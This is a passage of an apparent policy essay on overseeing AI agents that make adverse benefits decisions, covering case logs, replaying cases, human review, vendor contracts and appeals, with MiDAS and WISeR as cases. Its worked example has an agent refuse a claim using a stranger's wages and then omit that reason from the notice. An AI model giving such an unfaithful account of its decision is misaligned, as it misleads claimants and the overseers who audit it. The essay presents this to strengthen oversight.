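An agency can log everything its agent reads and run the same case again with one fact changed. It can't do that with an official, so it has less excuse for not knowing what drove the agent's result. This is a reply to a stronger objection, that nobody can see into an official's mind either. Caputo makes that point about human-written explanations, and courts usually accept the reason an official gives. According to the National Law Review's *Going Beyond*, they can look outside the record in unusual cases, as the Supreme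 Court did in *Department of Commerce v. New York* when it rejected a "contrived" reason.

### What belongs in the case record

The software that runs the agent should record each step as it happens. A summary the agent writes at the end has the same weakness as any other explanation it gives. The record should include the versions of the model and its instructions, everything the agent retrieved and when, and the text of the rule it applied. It should also include the agent's intermediate findings and first draft, and any changes staff made.

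Here is what such a record might contain for Pruitt:

| Item | Entry for March 10 |
| --- | --- |
| Versions | Model release 3.2; the state's instructions, version 14 |
| Tool calls | 9:02:07, wage search by Pruitt's Social Security number; 9:02:11, wage search for "Joan Hale", with no number |
| Database entries | First search: nursing home wages, number ending 7731. Second search: some of the same wages, plus $2,900 from a hotel for October to December, number ending 0417 |
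| Documents | 9:02:15, employer's letter, page 1 of 2 |
| Rule applied | Full text of the section on quitting, including the good-cause exception, in force since January 1 |
| Intermediate findings | "Claimant also works at a hotel." "Claimant probably left to work more hours there." |
| First draft | "You resigned without notice, apparently to work more hours at another job." |
| Human edits | None |
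| Final reason | "You quit your job voluntarily." |

Pruitt has never worked at a hotel. The wages belong to another Joan Hale, as the last four digits of the two numbers show. The agent searched for Pruitt's former name without her number, found a stranger's job and used it to explain why Pruitt had quit. It then cut the mention of the hotel when it shortened its draft to fit the notice.

Even the longer notice wouldn't have exposed this mistake, because it listed only the four quarters that count toward eligibility, and October to December was too recent to be one of them. The record also shows that the agent never opened page two of the employer's letter. Without the record, the state might fix the missing page and leave the faulty name search in place.

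Some information is the same for every claim, so the state can keep it in one place. Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier", a file that describes the system's purpose, where its data came from, how the agency tested it and how it has changed. Ascher and Lewis argue in *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI* that an agency using a language model to write regulations must explain how it chose and prompted the model and why it trusts the results. Their argument is about regulations, but a claimant has at least as much reason to ask for this explanation. If the agency keeps a dossier, each case record needs only the version numbers to link the decision to the right tests.

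### Running the case again

The record proves that the agent had the hotel entry before it refused Pruitt, but not that the entry made a difference, since the agent might have refused her anyway. To find out, the state can run the agent on the saved file again, with and without the entry.

Suppose the state runs the file 20 times with the hotel entry and 20 times without it, still leaving out page two. With the entry, the agent refuses the claim 18 times. Without it, the agent refuses 5 times and asks why Pruitt quit 15 times. That difference is too large to plausibly be chance, so the hotel entry affected the agent's decision, whatever the notice said. The state should then add page two and run the file again to check that the agent gets the right answer when it has the right evidence.

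Landau and colleagues set a stricter requirement that a system be able to reproduce a given decision, so that the same inputs give the same output when someone challenges it. This requires version control, or keeping every version of the software and knowing which one handled each case. The requirement is reasonable for a rules program but harder to meet with a language model, because repeated runs on the same case file can differ, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that the explanations can vary too. Exact replay may require the same random settings and even the same computing setup, and a vendor may have retired the model by the time of the appeal.

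Exact replay is also of limited use. Reproducing Pruitt's refusal would confirm that the agent can make this mistake, but it wouldn't show how often the agent does so or which fact caused it. Repeated runs give rough answers to both questions. Even if 20 runs all gave the same result, the rate of different results could still be as high as about 15%, by the rule of three. The best arrangement is probably to save the original steps exactly, keep the old model available for as long as possible, and use repeated runs to test which facts mattered.

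Repeated runs can also expose influences that wouldn't appear in any log. The Regulatory Review's *AI as “Arbitrary” Intelligence* (2026) warns that commercial models learn from sources such as social media posts, so they may weigh factors that Congress never meant an agency to consider. A record of Pruitt's claim wouldn't cover that training, but the state could rerun the saved file with a different name and see whether the result changes, much as Arcuschin and colleagues did with loan applications.

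When the vendor updates the model, the agency can easily check for changes by running the same saved cases through both versions before switching. Caputo argues that an update can amount to a change in the rule if it substantially alters who wins, which facts matter or how different groups fare. In that case, the agency should update its dossier, announce the change and explain what effects it expects.

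### Letting a rules program make the decision

An agency can avoid part of the problem by having the model only fill in a form with facts from the file, while a conventional rules program applies the law to them and decides the claim. Young describes a similar earlier method that translates a question into computer code and runs it. The reasoning is faithful by construction because the code produces the answer.

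For Pruitt's claim, the form might have fields for whether she quit, why, whether she had reported unsafe conditions, and when. The model would have to give a page number and a quotation for each answer. It couldn't find a quotation to support its guess about the hotel, so the program could stop until someone had asked Pruitt for her reasons. If the model still entered something false, a reviewer would have only a few short answers to check.

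The guarantee doesn't cover the information the model enters in the form. If the model enters the wrong person's wages, the program will apply the law to those wages. Someone also has to translate the law into code correctly, which the designers of Robodebt did not do.

"Good cause" is also hard to reduce to a checklist. Young notes that the translation method doesn't work for open-ended questions. Landau and colleagues warn against letting a program's criteria replace a legal standard such as "medical necessity". If the program checks for five signs of it, a patient must still be able to show it in a sixth way. A program that accepted only unsafe conditions and illness as good cause would wrongly refuse someone who quit because their employer had stopped paying them.

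It makes sense to let a program handle wages, dates and deadlines, where the rules are fixed and the state chatbots made most of their mistakes. When a claim depends on a judgment like good cause, the model can collect the evidence for each side and the program can send the file to an adjudicator. Sending these cases to a person gives up some of the savings from automation, but an unfaithful explanation would be hardest to catch in them.

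### Contracts, storage and privacy

The agency may not own the records it needs. Contractors build many government systems on top of another company's model, so the agency may know little about how the model works. Developers also have a commercial reason to hide raw reasoning, since competitors could use it to train their own models. Davies and Bearman recommend giving governments and other qualified outsiders access to the raw reasoning text rather than a summary. AI companies have already shared raw reasoning with the evaluation group METR under agreed terms.

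An agency has the most bargaining power before it signs the contract. It should insist on terms that:

- give it the complete log of every case, including the raw reasoning where the model produces any;
- require warning before the vendor changes or retires a model, and access to the old version while people can still challenge its decisions;
- let it keep the records in a usable form if it changes vendors;
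- allow it to show the records to claimants, appeal officials and courts;
- forbid the vendor to train models on people's files.

Where a vendor still keeps something secret, Caputo would have the agency state what is missing and why, so a court can judge whether the secrecy is justified. If a vendor won't provide even the log, the agency shouldn't use its product for adverse decisions. An agency could also run an open-weight model on its own computers, which makes old versions much easier to keep. But it would need staff who can maintain the system, and may have to settle for a weaker model.

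The agency should keep each record for as long as anyone can still act on the decision. Pruitt has 30 days to appeal, but a court case could take years, and the state might demand repayment long after granting a claim. An agency should not be able to demand repayment after deleting its record of how it made the decision. The text of a case takes up little space, so cost is a weak reason to delete it early.

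Privacy is a better reason for limits. A full record collects details of someone's wages, health and family problems in one place, and it can include other people's information. Pruitt needs to know that the agent attributed a hotel job to her, but she doesn't need the other Joan Hale's full Social Security number. The state can hide most of the number and still show her that it isn't hers. It should also restrict which staff can open the record and log each time they do.

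The agency should limit what the agent can retrieve. If the wage database had required a Social Security number for every search, the agent would never have seen the other woman's wages, and Pruitt's file would not have contained them. The agency can't solve the problem by deleting whatever turned out to be irrelevant, because the hotel entry is the evidence of the mistake.

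## Putting a human reviewer before an adverse decision

Nobody at the agency read Joan Pruitt's refusal before she did. The usual remedy is human review, in which an official with the authority, time and information to reach a different result examines the case before the decision is issued. Agencies that adopt AI nearly always promise some form of this, but it can offer little protection. In Michigan, staff had handled about 10,000 of the MiDAS fraud findings that the state later reversed.

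### How MiDAS turned silence into fraud

Michigan switched on MiDAS, a $47 million rules program, in October 2013. Gilman (2026), in *Code and Consequences*, reports that the unemployment agency also laid off a third of its staff, including nearly all of its fraud investigators. A 2020 ruling by the federal district court in Detroit, *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, describes most of what the software then did:

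1. It compared claimants' records with the wages that employers had reported. Employers often reported pay by the quarter, and the agency spread it evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with annual income. Someone laid off in mid-February could therefore seem to be working until the end of March while claiming benefits.
2. When it found a mismatch, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. People who had chosen electronic messages had 10 days to answer, and people who used paper had 14.
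3. If no answer came, it recorded that the claimant had knowingly and intentionally lied or concealed something. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if the claimant also wrote that any mistake was unintentional. The software had no means of judging intent.
4. It issued two notices with the same title and form number, plus a bill for the overpayment and a penalty of two to four times that amount. The notices gave no reason for thinking that the claimant had acted deliberately.
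5. If the claimant didn't appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment, then took tax refunds and finally wages.

Many of these people had stopped claiming benefits long before. According to Government Technology, the software decided cases going back to 2007. Patti Jo Cahoo's questionnaire appeared in her online account ten months after her benefits ended. She admitted deleting the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming anything. Because she hadn't replied, the agency found a year later that she had committed fraud, and charged her $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380.

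The agency's consultants, CSG, had advised it to make clear that people had to answer, but the new questionnaire left out the warning that not answering would lead to a fraud finding. The agency did adopt CSG's policy of spreading income. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff were "reluctant to render a fraud determination", though that reluctance was probably the agency's best safeguard.

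Officials could take over from the software at every stage except sending the questionnaire, but they had to apply the same "logic trees", the branching rules that the agency had written for MiDAS. An official who opened Cahoo's file and saw no reply was supposed to find fraud, as the software would have. Taking over a case didn't amount to human review, because the official had no real authority to reach a different result. An agency lawyer testified that he had advised against these rules and that nobody had listened.

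Sometimes the agency couldn't tell whether a person had made the decision. A state witness said an examiner had made the fraud findings against another claimant, Kristen Mendyk. But the system had marked the decisive steps "batch", its label for automatic changes, and they had happened within seconds of each other between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m.

Gilman repeats an early statement by the Sixth Circuit that no human took part at all. At that stage, the court had to assume that the claimants' allegations were true, and the evidence that came out later was less clear-cut. In its 2023 decision in the same case, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc.*, the court noted that the state had sent all four remaining claimants questionnaires and notices, and had taken money from them only months or years later. The court ruled for two supervisors without deciding whether the forms had violated due process.

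The agency switched off automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Its director at the time said staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to a 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*. The US Labor Department told her in September 2015 that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system". She replied that her staff had found no such limit in the federal rules.

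The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) describes a settlement in which the state agreed to have trained staff review every potential fraud case, send fraud findings by mail as well as email, and hold off collecting while an appeal was pending. The pause on collection mattered to people like Grant Bauserman, who had protested on time against a demand for $19,910. The state took his tax refund anyway, then declared the demand void three months later. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court held that people in his position could sue the state for damages.

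### What the 93% figure covers

MiDAS is best known for its 93% error rate, which comes from a review of 22,427 fraud findings it made by itself between October 2013 and August 2015. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) reports that 20,965 of those cases were not fraud.

Later accounts often misstate this review. The agency did it itself, as FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016) reported at the time, but States Newsroom and a federal appeals court credit it to the state's auditor general. The 93% covers only determinations made by the computer system, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. Ho and colleagues apply it to nearly 40,000 accusations.

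The agency then reviewed the remaining cases, including those with some staff involvement. It published interim figures in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) and final ones in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| Review | Who made the fraud finding | Cases reviewed | Findings reversed |
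| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017, interim | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017, final | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017, final | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final review left out anyone who had appealed. MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017) reports that the agency reversed 43,928 fraud findings, or about 70%, across the review's two groups. In most of these cases, the agency said, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone. The figures therefore measure how often the state wrongly found fraud, and would be a poor estimate of how often it got the overpayment wrong.

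Cases with human involvement had an error rate about half as high, which is some evidence that it helped. But investigators didn't receive a random sample of cases, and theirs may have contained stronger evidence. Their error rate was still 44%, which is terrible for accusations of fraud.

The interim review explains why staff missed so much. In 72% of its reversals, the original finding had relied on wages averaged over a quarter, so investigators couldn't see which weeks the person had worked. Another 15% of the reversals came after the agency reached the claimant and learned something new. Reading the original files more carefully wouldn't have fixed either kind of case, because someone had to get weekly pay records or contact the claimant.

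### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people mostly can't do the oversight the policies assign them. He also argued that the policies cause harm by making faulty tools look safe and letting agencies and vendors escape responsibility for them. Green would require an agency, before adopting a tool, to produce evidence that its form of oversight works and to submit that evidence for public approval.

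This seems right about who should bear the burden of proof, but it doesn't justify letting an agent refuse people without review, and Michigan's computer-only cases were the worst.

The main worry is automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output even when evidence in front of them contradicts it. Experiments have produced mixed results, partly because they measure different things.

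*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the third conducted with civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This counts against the idea that people defer to computers in particular, but a reviewer who accepts bad advice equally readily from either source will still miss the error. In the second experiment, people followed advice more often when it matched a group stereotype. The civil servants did not, possibly because a recent scandal over discriminatory fraud detection in Dutch childcare benefits had made them wary.

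Child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, caught errors in the software they use. They decide which calls about possible abuse to investigate, and the software gives them a risk score for each. For a while, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that the workers were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even though they didn't know about the fault and overriding the software could require a supervisor's approval. They could form their own view from the details of the call and the family's records.

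Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Half of them got sound advice, while the others got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The doctors with sound advice scored 84.9% and the others 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The trial was small, and diagnosing patients differs from deciding benefits claims, but the result should concern any agency that relies on training alone to prevent automation bias.

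Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making a decision. The combination outperformed both when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better, presumably because people overrode good advice as well as bad.

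*Due Process on Hold* cites a trial in which accurate chatbots helped benefits caseworkers. The trial tested whether an AI's advice improves caseworkers' performance, but an agency that has staff review an agent's decisions needs to know whether their review improves those decisions.

Together, these studies suggest that a reviewer is most useful when they know something the agent doesn't. As agents get better at reading files, an official who only rereads the same file will add less and less, and may eventually do more harm than good. The official can still learn something that isn't in the file by calling Pruitt and asking why she quit.

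### What the official sees

The adjudication tools that Ho and colleagues survey leave very different jobs to staff.

| Tool | What it gives staff | What staff do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wisconsin, unemployment claims | The claims it didn't release for payment | Decide them by hand |
| Connecticut, food assistance renewals | A case it has sorted as "change" or "no change" | Follow up where needed, without having to verify cases it has cleared |
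| Georgia, food assistance renewals | Red flags where the application and existing records differ | Check the flags |
| Nevada, unemployment claims | The facts it has gathered and a recommendation | Consider the recommendation when assessing the case |
| Nevada, unemployment appeals | A recommended decision with the law it relied on | Verify it, then issue the ruling |

A red flag points an official to a specific conflict in the evidence, which helps if the software has flagged the right one, whereas a recommendation gives the official an answer before they have thought about the question. Staff may not even realize that software wrote what they are reading. At one food assistance agency, some workers thought a bot's notes asking for individual review came from a colleague who was avoiding work.

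Nevada's appeals tool uses the documents, a transcript of the Zoom hearing, earlier cases and the law. It then recommends that the referee approve, deny or modify the claim, according to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*. The state planned for a committee to check the system weekly while staff fine-tuned it and quarterly after launch.

The referee has a big advantage over most reviewers because they ran the hearing and heard the claimant speak before the AI wrote anything. If a draft leaves out the claimant's best point, the referee may well remember it. An official who reviews an initial refusal usually knows the claimant only through the file.

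Nevada's estimate of how long it takes to check the AI's decision has grown. In Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), a state official said the AI took two minutes to produce a decision and the check took another three to five. By March 2026 the agency's estimate for the check was 10 to 30 minutes, according to The Nevada Independent. The longer estimate is more believable for a ruling that depends on a hearing transcript, but it means the tool may save no time on an easy appeal, which a referee could already finish in ten minutes.

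The launch was late because the tool wasn't accurate enough, according to the Associated Press' *Nevada to use AI for unemployment appeals, some lawmakers skeptical* (2026), and the project's total cost reached $2.6 million. Even the contract's standard of nine correct decisions out of ten leaves a lot for referees to catch:

errors that reach people = errors in the drafts × share that reviewers miss

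If 10% of the drafts are wrong, 4% of the final rulings will be wrong if referees catch 60% of the errors, and 9% if they catch only 10%. The state can measure the accuracy of its drafts before launch, but the share of errors that referees catch may change over time. Skip Daly, a Nevada state senator, predicts that it will fall: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." A former deputy director at the US Labor Department was similarly concerned about staff who only have to tick a box while under pressure to clear a backlog.

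### How many reviewers it takes

Suppose that an agent drafts 1,000 adverse decisions a day and that each reviewer works seven hours, or 420 minutes:

reviewers needed = drafts × minutes per draft ÷ 420

| Minutes per draft | Reviewers needed | Drafts each can review in a day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 5 | 210 |
| 5 | 12 | 84 |
| 10 | 24 | 42 |
| 20 | 48 | 21 |
| 30 | 72 | 14 |

These numbers don't allow for leave, meetings or overlong calls, so a real office would need more people. They also offer a simple way to check any agency's claim that humans review its decisions. If an agency has 1,000 adverse drafts a day and five reviewers, each draft gets two minutes, but just reading a 600-word draft at an ordinary speed takes two and a half.

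At $45 an hour, a 20-minute review costs $15, so the 48 reviewers cost $15,000 a day. If a wrongful refusal costs the claimant $4,000, as in the earlier example of a phone call, the reviewers pay for themselves by preventing four a day. An agent that gets 3% of its adverse drafts wrong produces 30 wrong drafts a day, so the reviewers would have to catch only about one in eight. Two-minute reviews would cost only $1,500 a day, but that money is wasted if the reviewers catch nothing.

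Because the agency pays the reviewers' wages but the claimant bears the $4,000 cost, an agency that bought an AI agent to save staff time will be tempted to cut the minutes reviewers spend on each case. Nobody outside the agency will notice unless it has to publish those figures.

### Making the review real

An agency can make reviewers decide before they see the agent's draft. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this in an experiment with 199 people choosing healthier ingredients for meals. Designs that forced people to think, including one that asked for their own answer first, reduced their reliance on wrong AI advice more than explanations alone did. People liked these designs least, so an agency should expect complaints.

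The reviewer could answer a few questions instead of writing a whole decision. In Pruitt's case, the screen could show both pages of her employer's letter, with questions about why she left, whether she had complained, and what evidence was missing. The system would hide the draft until the reviewer had answered. An official who had just written "complained about staffing, page 2" would be unlikely to approve a notice that gave the reason as "voluntary quit". If this is too slow for every case, the agency could do it for a random tenth of them. If this added 20 minutes to each of those 100 files, the agency would need about five more reviewers.

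Another option is to test reviewers by planting errors. Airport security already does this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags to see whether screeners notice them. An agency could add ten altered copies of old files to the queue each day, each with a draft decision that skips a page, applies an outdated rule or uses another person's wages. It should tell staff that it does this and make sure that no planted decision reaches a real claimant.

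With 48 reviewers, each would get a planted file about once a week. That's too few to judge any individual, but over a month of 20 working days the reviewers would see 200 between them. If they caught 130, the agency could estimate that they catch about 65% of such errors, give or take 7 percentage points. It should report the result by type of error, because staff may be good at spotting a wrong date but bad at noticing a missing page.

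**Override rates**, the share of drafts that reviewers change, are easier to collect but harder to read. A low rate could mean that the agent is excellent or that nobody is checking. The agency can tell these apart by using the error rate from its tests:

share of errors caught ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If 3% of draft adverse decisions are wrong and reviewers override 1% of all drafts, they catch at most a third of the errors. The agency should also look at individual reviewers, since someone who approves 200 drafts in a row at ninety seconds each probably isn't reading them. Setting a target for overrides would be a mistake, because staff would meet it by changing good decisions.

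Reviewers also need to be able to **disagree without a penalty**. CSG's proposal for Michigan was better than what the agency built, because an examiner would have considered each recommendation. But an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, while one who agreed could move on. Workers in Allegheny County overrode bad scores despite a similar rule, but there's no good reason to make the safer choice harder. The agency could instead require a short written reason for either choice. Productivity targets also shouldn't penalize disagreement, since a reviewer who disagrees has to call people and rewrite the notice, and will finish fewer cases.

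Finally, an agency can **let the agent grant claims and leave refusals to people**. Suppose the agent handles 4,000 claims a day and would refuse 1,000 of them. At 20 minutes per claim, reviewing all 4,000 would take 191 people, while reviewing only the refusals would take 48. Wisconsin's tool worked roughly this way and removed 169,257 holds on claims between December 2020 and June 2021. State auditors told the agency to keep monitoring the tool's accuracy. The agency declined, saying it only needed to retrain the model after a significant change, such as a change in the law. But without monitoring, it wouldn't know whether the model was still accurate.

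So reviewers should also check some grants, after the claimant has been paid. Mixing 100 grants into the daily queue would take about five more people. A reviewer who opened Pruitt's file, with the draft hidden, would then not be able to assume that the agent had proposed refusing her.

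## Giving the person an appeal that works

Even careful reviewers will approve some wrongful refusals, and nobody reviewed Joan Pruitt's. She has until April 9 to appeal. How much an appeal can help her depends on choices her state made long before she filed: whether it pays her during the appeal, who has to prove what, which documents she sees, who decides and how soon, and whether that person may question the agent as well as its decision.

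Landau and colleagues want agencies to settle such points before they build or buy a system. Designers should begin with the ways a decision can go wrong. The training data may be biased, the software may misstate the law, the person's records may be inaccurate, or an official may misread a sound recommendation. A statistical tool will also get some cases wrong even when everything works as intended. People need different evidence to challenge each of these errors. Pruitt can correct a wage record with a pay stub, but she can't show that the agent's instructions misstate the law unless she can see them.

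Landau and colleagues propose involving the people affected, and the lawyers who handle their appeals, from the first discussions. They also propose giving every system an "off-ramp", so the agency can stop using it if people prove unable to contest its decisions. Stopping may be hard for an agency that has let its staff go, as Michigan did when it adopted MiDAS.

The group wanted binding federal standards that built on an executive order from President Biden. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, and M-25-21 requires federal agencies to offer an appeal only when appropriate.

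### How a refusal works in WISeR

WISeR, the Medicare trial in six states, covers 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain. The health research group KFF estimated that the trial would affect 207,500 people in its first year, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose services with a history of fraud or overuse, and some of these services can injure patients who don't need them.

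Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), a doctor can ask for approval before treating a patient. A private company checks the medical records with AI and normally has three days to answer, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. Before the company refuses a request, one of its clinicians must confirm that the request doesn't meet Medicare's criteria. An executive at Humata, one of the companies, told the trade association HFMA that its software never refuses requests and only flags those it can't clear. After a refusal, the doctor can resubmit the request as often as they like and ask to discuss the case with a clinician who knows the specialty. A doctor can also treat the patient without asking first, but then the company reviews the claim before Medicare pays.

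Resubmitting a refused request is not the same as appealing it. Noridian, Medicare's contractor for Arizona and Washington, reminded doctors in *WISeR Connection* (2026) that they can appeal only a denied claim, and there is no claim until the patient has had the treatment. Someone whose injection the company refuses to approve can therefore appeal only after having the injection anyway and waiting for Medicare to deny payment.

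### Who pays while the appeal is pending

CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* says that the trial preserves all appeal rights. It also says that after a refusal, the doctor must give the patient a notice of non-coverage before providing the treatment. Such a notice usually makes the patient responsible for the bill. So the formal right to appeal is unchanged, but a patient who can't risk having to pay for the treatment can't use that right.

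Appeals work better in food assistance, where a household that asks for a hearing in time usually keeps its benefits until the ruling, although it must repay them if it loses. *Goldberg* requires a hearing before welfare benefits are cut off, but *Mathews* does not require one for disability benefits.

Pruitt has no payments to continue because her claim is new. If the agent had approved it and her employer had appealed, the state would have had to keep paying her during the appeal, under the Supreme Court's decision in *California Department of Human Resources Development v. Java* (1971). So the agent's first decision determines who bears the cost of waiting. If her appeal takes ten weeks, she goes without $4,000. The state could pay her provisionally, but if she lost, she would owe $4,000 that she had probably spent on rent. A fast ruling is probably the better remedy for new claims. Existing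 benefits should continue automatically during an appeal, because the people who most need the money may miss the deadline for asking that payments continue.

### What the person has to prove, and with which documents

WISeR requires the doctor to send everything needed to show that the treatment qualifies. CMS has written standard reasons for refusals. One, for a type of knee surgery, is that the documentation doesn't show symptoms other than pain, such as locking or popping. This is far more useful than "voluntary quit", because the doctor learns what to add. But the doctor would get the same reason if they had already sent a page describing the locking and the software missed it. The guide's list of what a refusal letter must contain doesn't include whether AI was used or which pages it read.

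In most states, a worker who quit must prove good cause. That's reasonable for facts only the worker knows. But Pruitt's state already had page two of her employer's letter, and she shouldn't lose for failing to prove something in the state's own files. The state should have to show what its agent read, and if it accuses someone of fraud, it should have to prove the accusation. Robodebt and MiDAS instead treated a person's failure to respond as proof against them.

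The simplest way to do this is to automatically send the case record to everyone who appeals. Pruitt would then see the unopened page and the other Joan Hale's hotel job. The record must also include data from contractors. Gilman describes how the Social Security Administration used property searches by the data company LexisNexis. The company said the accuracy rules for credit reports didn't apply to its searches, and the agency relied on this to deny people the chance to contest the results.

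Patients and doctors can't contest a decision they haven't received, and in WISeR's first months some didn't get a letter. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS in March 2026 for records about the trial. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) announced the release of about 1,000 pages, and *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment* (Cohen and Guariglia, 2026) announced over 800 more. The second batch includes warnings that CMS sent to four of the six companies, and *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson) summarizes them. In February, CMS told Genzeon that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, and told Zyter it had learned that the company had sent no letters. In March, it told Virtix that doctors had complained of blank or incomplete ones.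 Zyter replied that its problems were technical and hadn't affected clinical review.

### Who decides, and what they earn

A resubmitted request goes back to the company that refused it, and the company earns a fee for each refusal that stands:

fee = average Medicare spending on the treatment × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The discount removes savings that Medicare's older checks would have made anyway. Suppose a treatment costs Medicare $8,000 on average and the discount is 10%. A company then needs only 85% of the available quality points to earn the full fee of $1,800 for refusing the treatment. The worst possible score reduces the fee by 10%, to $1,620.

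CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* gives the agency's defence. A clinician reviews every refusal, and CMS audits the companies' decisions. A company gets one fee per patient for each treatment, however often the doctor resubmits, and it pays to process each resubmission. It loses the fee if a resubmission or an appeal succeeds. CMS can also withhold payment or remove a company from the trial.

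Losing the fee should deter companies from wrongful refusals when doctors challenge them, and unlimited resubmission makes challenges easier than in many programs. But a company earns as much from a wrongful refusal that nobody challenges as from a correct one. The quality penalty is also weak, since a company with the worst score still earns more than one with a perfect score if 12% more of its refusals stand. The threat of removal probably matters more, if CMS is willing to carry it out.

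In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court let private insurers' staff hear Medicare appeals, partly because the insurers paid claims with federal money and had no stake in the result. WISeR companies do have a stake when they reconsider their own refusals. Formal appeals, however, go first to the regional Medicare contractor and later to independent reviewers and judges.

But the contractor isn't an independent reviewer. In the legal decision *U.S. Department of Health and Human Services* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies, because contractors must follow the companies' determinations when processing claims. The health department had argued that the trial was voluntary and didn't change the coverage rules. GAO answered that doctors' participation was largely involuntary. It also said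 that new reviewers with new technology and a new pay structure could change the results, though it didn't find that they had.

### How long it takes

EFF found that one WISeR request went unanswered for 83 days. Two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. The refusals could have been wrongful, or many of the requests could have been poor, but CMS told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Hanson cites an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, where approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to get within about two. Hanson also notes that CMS's letters are not proof that anyone lost necessary care.

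Ohio's company, Innovaccer, hadn't finished its software a month before the launch, so it told CMS it would approve every request until the software was ready. CMS could make this a general rule by treating any request as approved once the deadline passes, so that the company bears the consequences of its own delay.

Unemployment appeals are slower. Under federal rules, states should decide at least 60% of first appeals within 30 days and 80% within 45. If Pruitt appeals on April 6 and her case is one of the slower ones, she could still be waiting in late May.

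### Questioning the system as well as the case

Robodebt's victims could appeal to a tribunal, and some of them won. From March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney ruled in several cases that averaged income couldn't prove a debt. The government didn't appeal these rulings, but it kept issuing debts on the same basis for more than two years. Decisions at that level weren't published, so other people couldn't cite them.

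An appeal official therefore needs the power to rule on the method, and the agency should have to publish the ruling and either follow it or appeal. In Pruitt's case, the referee should be able to order the state to run her file again without the hotel entry, and to rule that a search by name alone is not evidence of anyone's wages. Landau and colleagues recommend special training in the risks of automated systems for appeal officials, including administrative law judges. Agencies may object that referees aren't software experts and will contradict each other, but referees also disagree about good cause, and higher appeals exist partly to settle such disagreements.

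### Why appeals miss most errors

Suppose an agency wrongly refuses 10,000 people. If 10% of them appeal and 80% of those win, the appeals put 800 cases right and leave 9,200 wrong:

share put right = share who appeal × share who win

These rates are realistic. According to KFF, the private Medicare Advantage plans that many older Americans choose instead of traditional Medicare refused 3.2 million requests for prior approval in 2023, in full or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and 81.7% of those appeals succeeded at least partly, so appeals changed fewer than one refusal in ten.

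People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so most of the unappealed refusals may have been right. But even if only 30% of them were wrong, that would be nearly 850,000 errors, compared with roughly 306,000 refusals that appeals changed.

Figures for WISeR are scarce, and Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data in June (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). A blogger, theblueyankee, in *Tech "Doctors" Coming Soon*, cites a *Washington Post* report that about 62% of requests in Texas were approved at first and 84% after a physician's review. If so, physicians reversed 22 of every 38 initial refusals, or about 58%. These figures are second-hand and don't measure appeals, but they suggest that a review can correct far more cases than an appeal if it doesn't depend on the patient's persistence.

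Many people give up because challenging a decision takes effort. CBS News' *Medicare's AI push snarls patients and doctors in errors and delays* describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who lives two and a half hours from his clinic. He had already made an extra trip because of WISeR when the clinic asked him to come in again to fill out a form about his pain, and he hasn't gone.

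Landau and colleagues rightly suggest that agencies monitor how often people challenge decisions, since a high rate may mean the system is flawed. However, a low rate is not evidence that the system is sound.

### Are individual hearings worth keeping?

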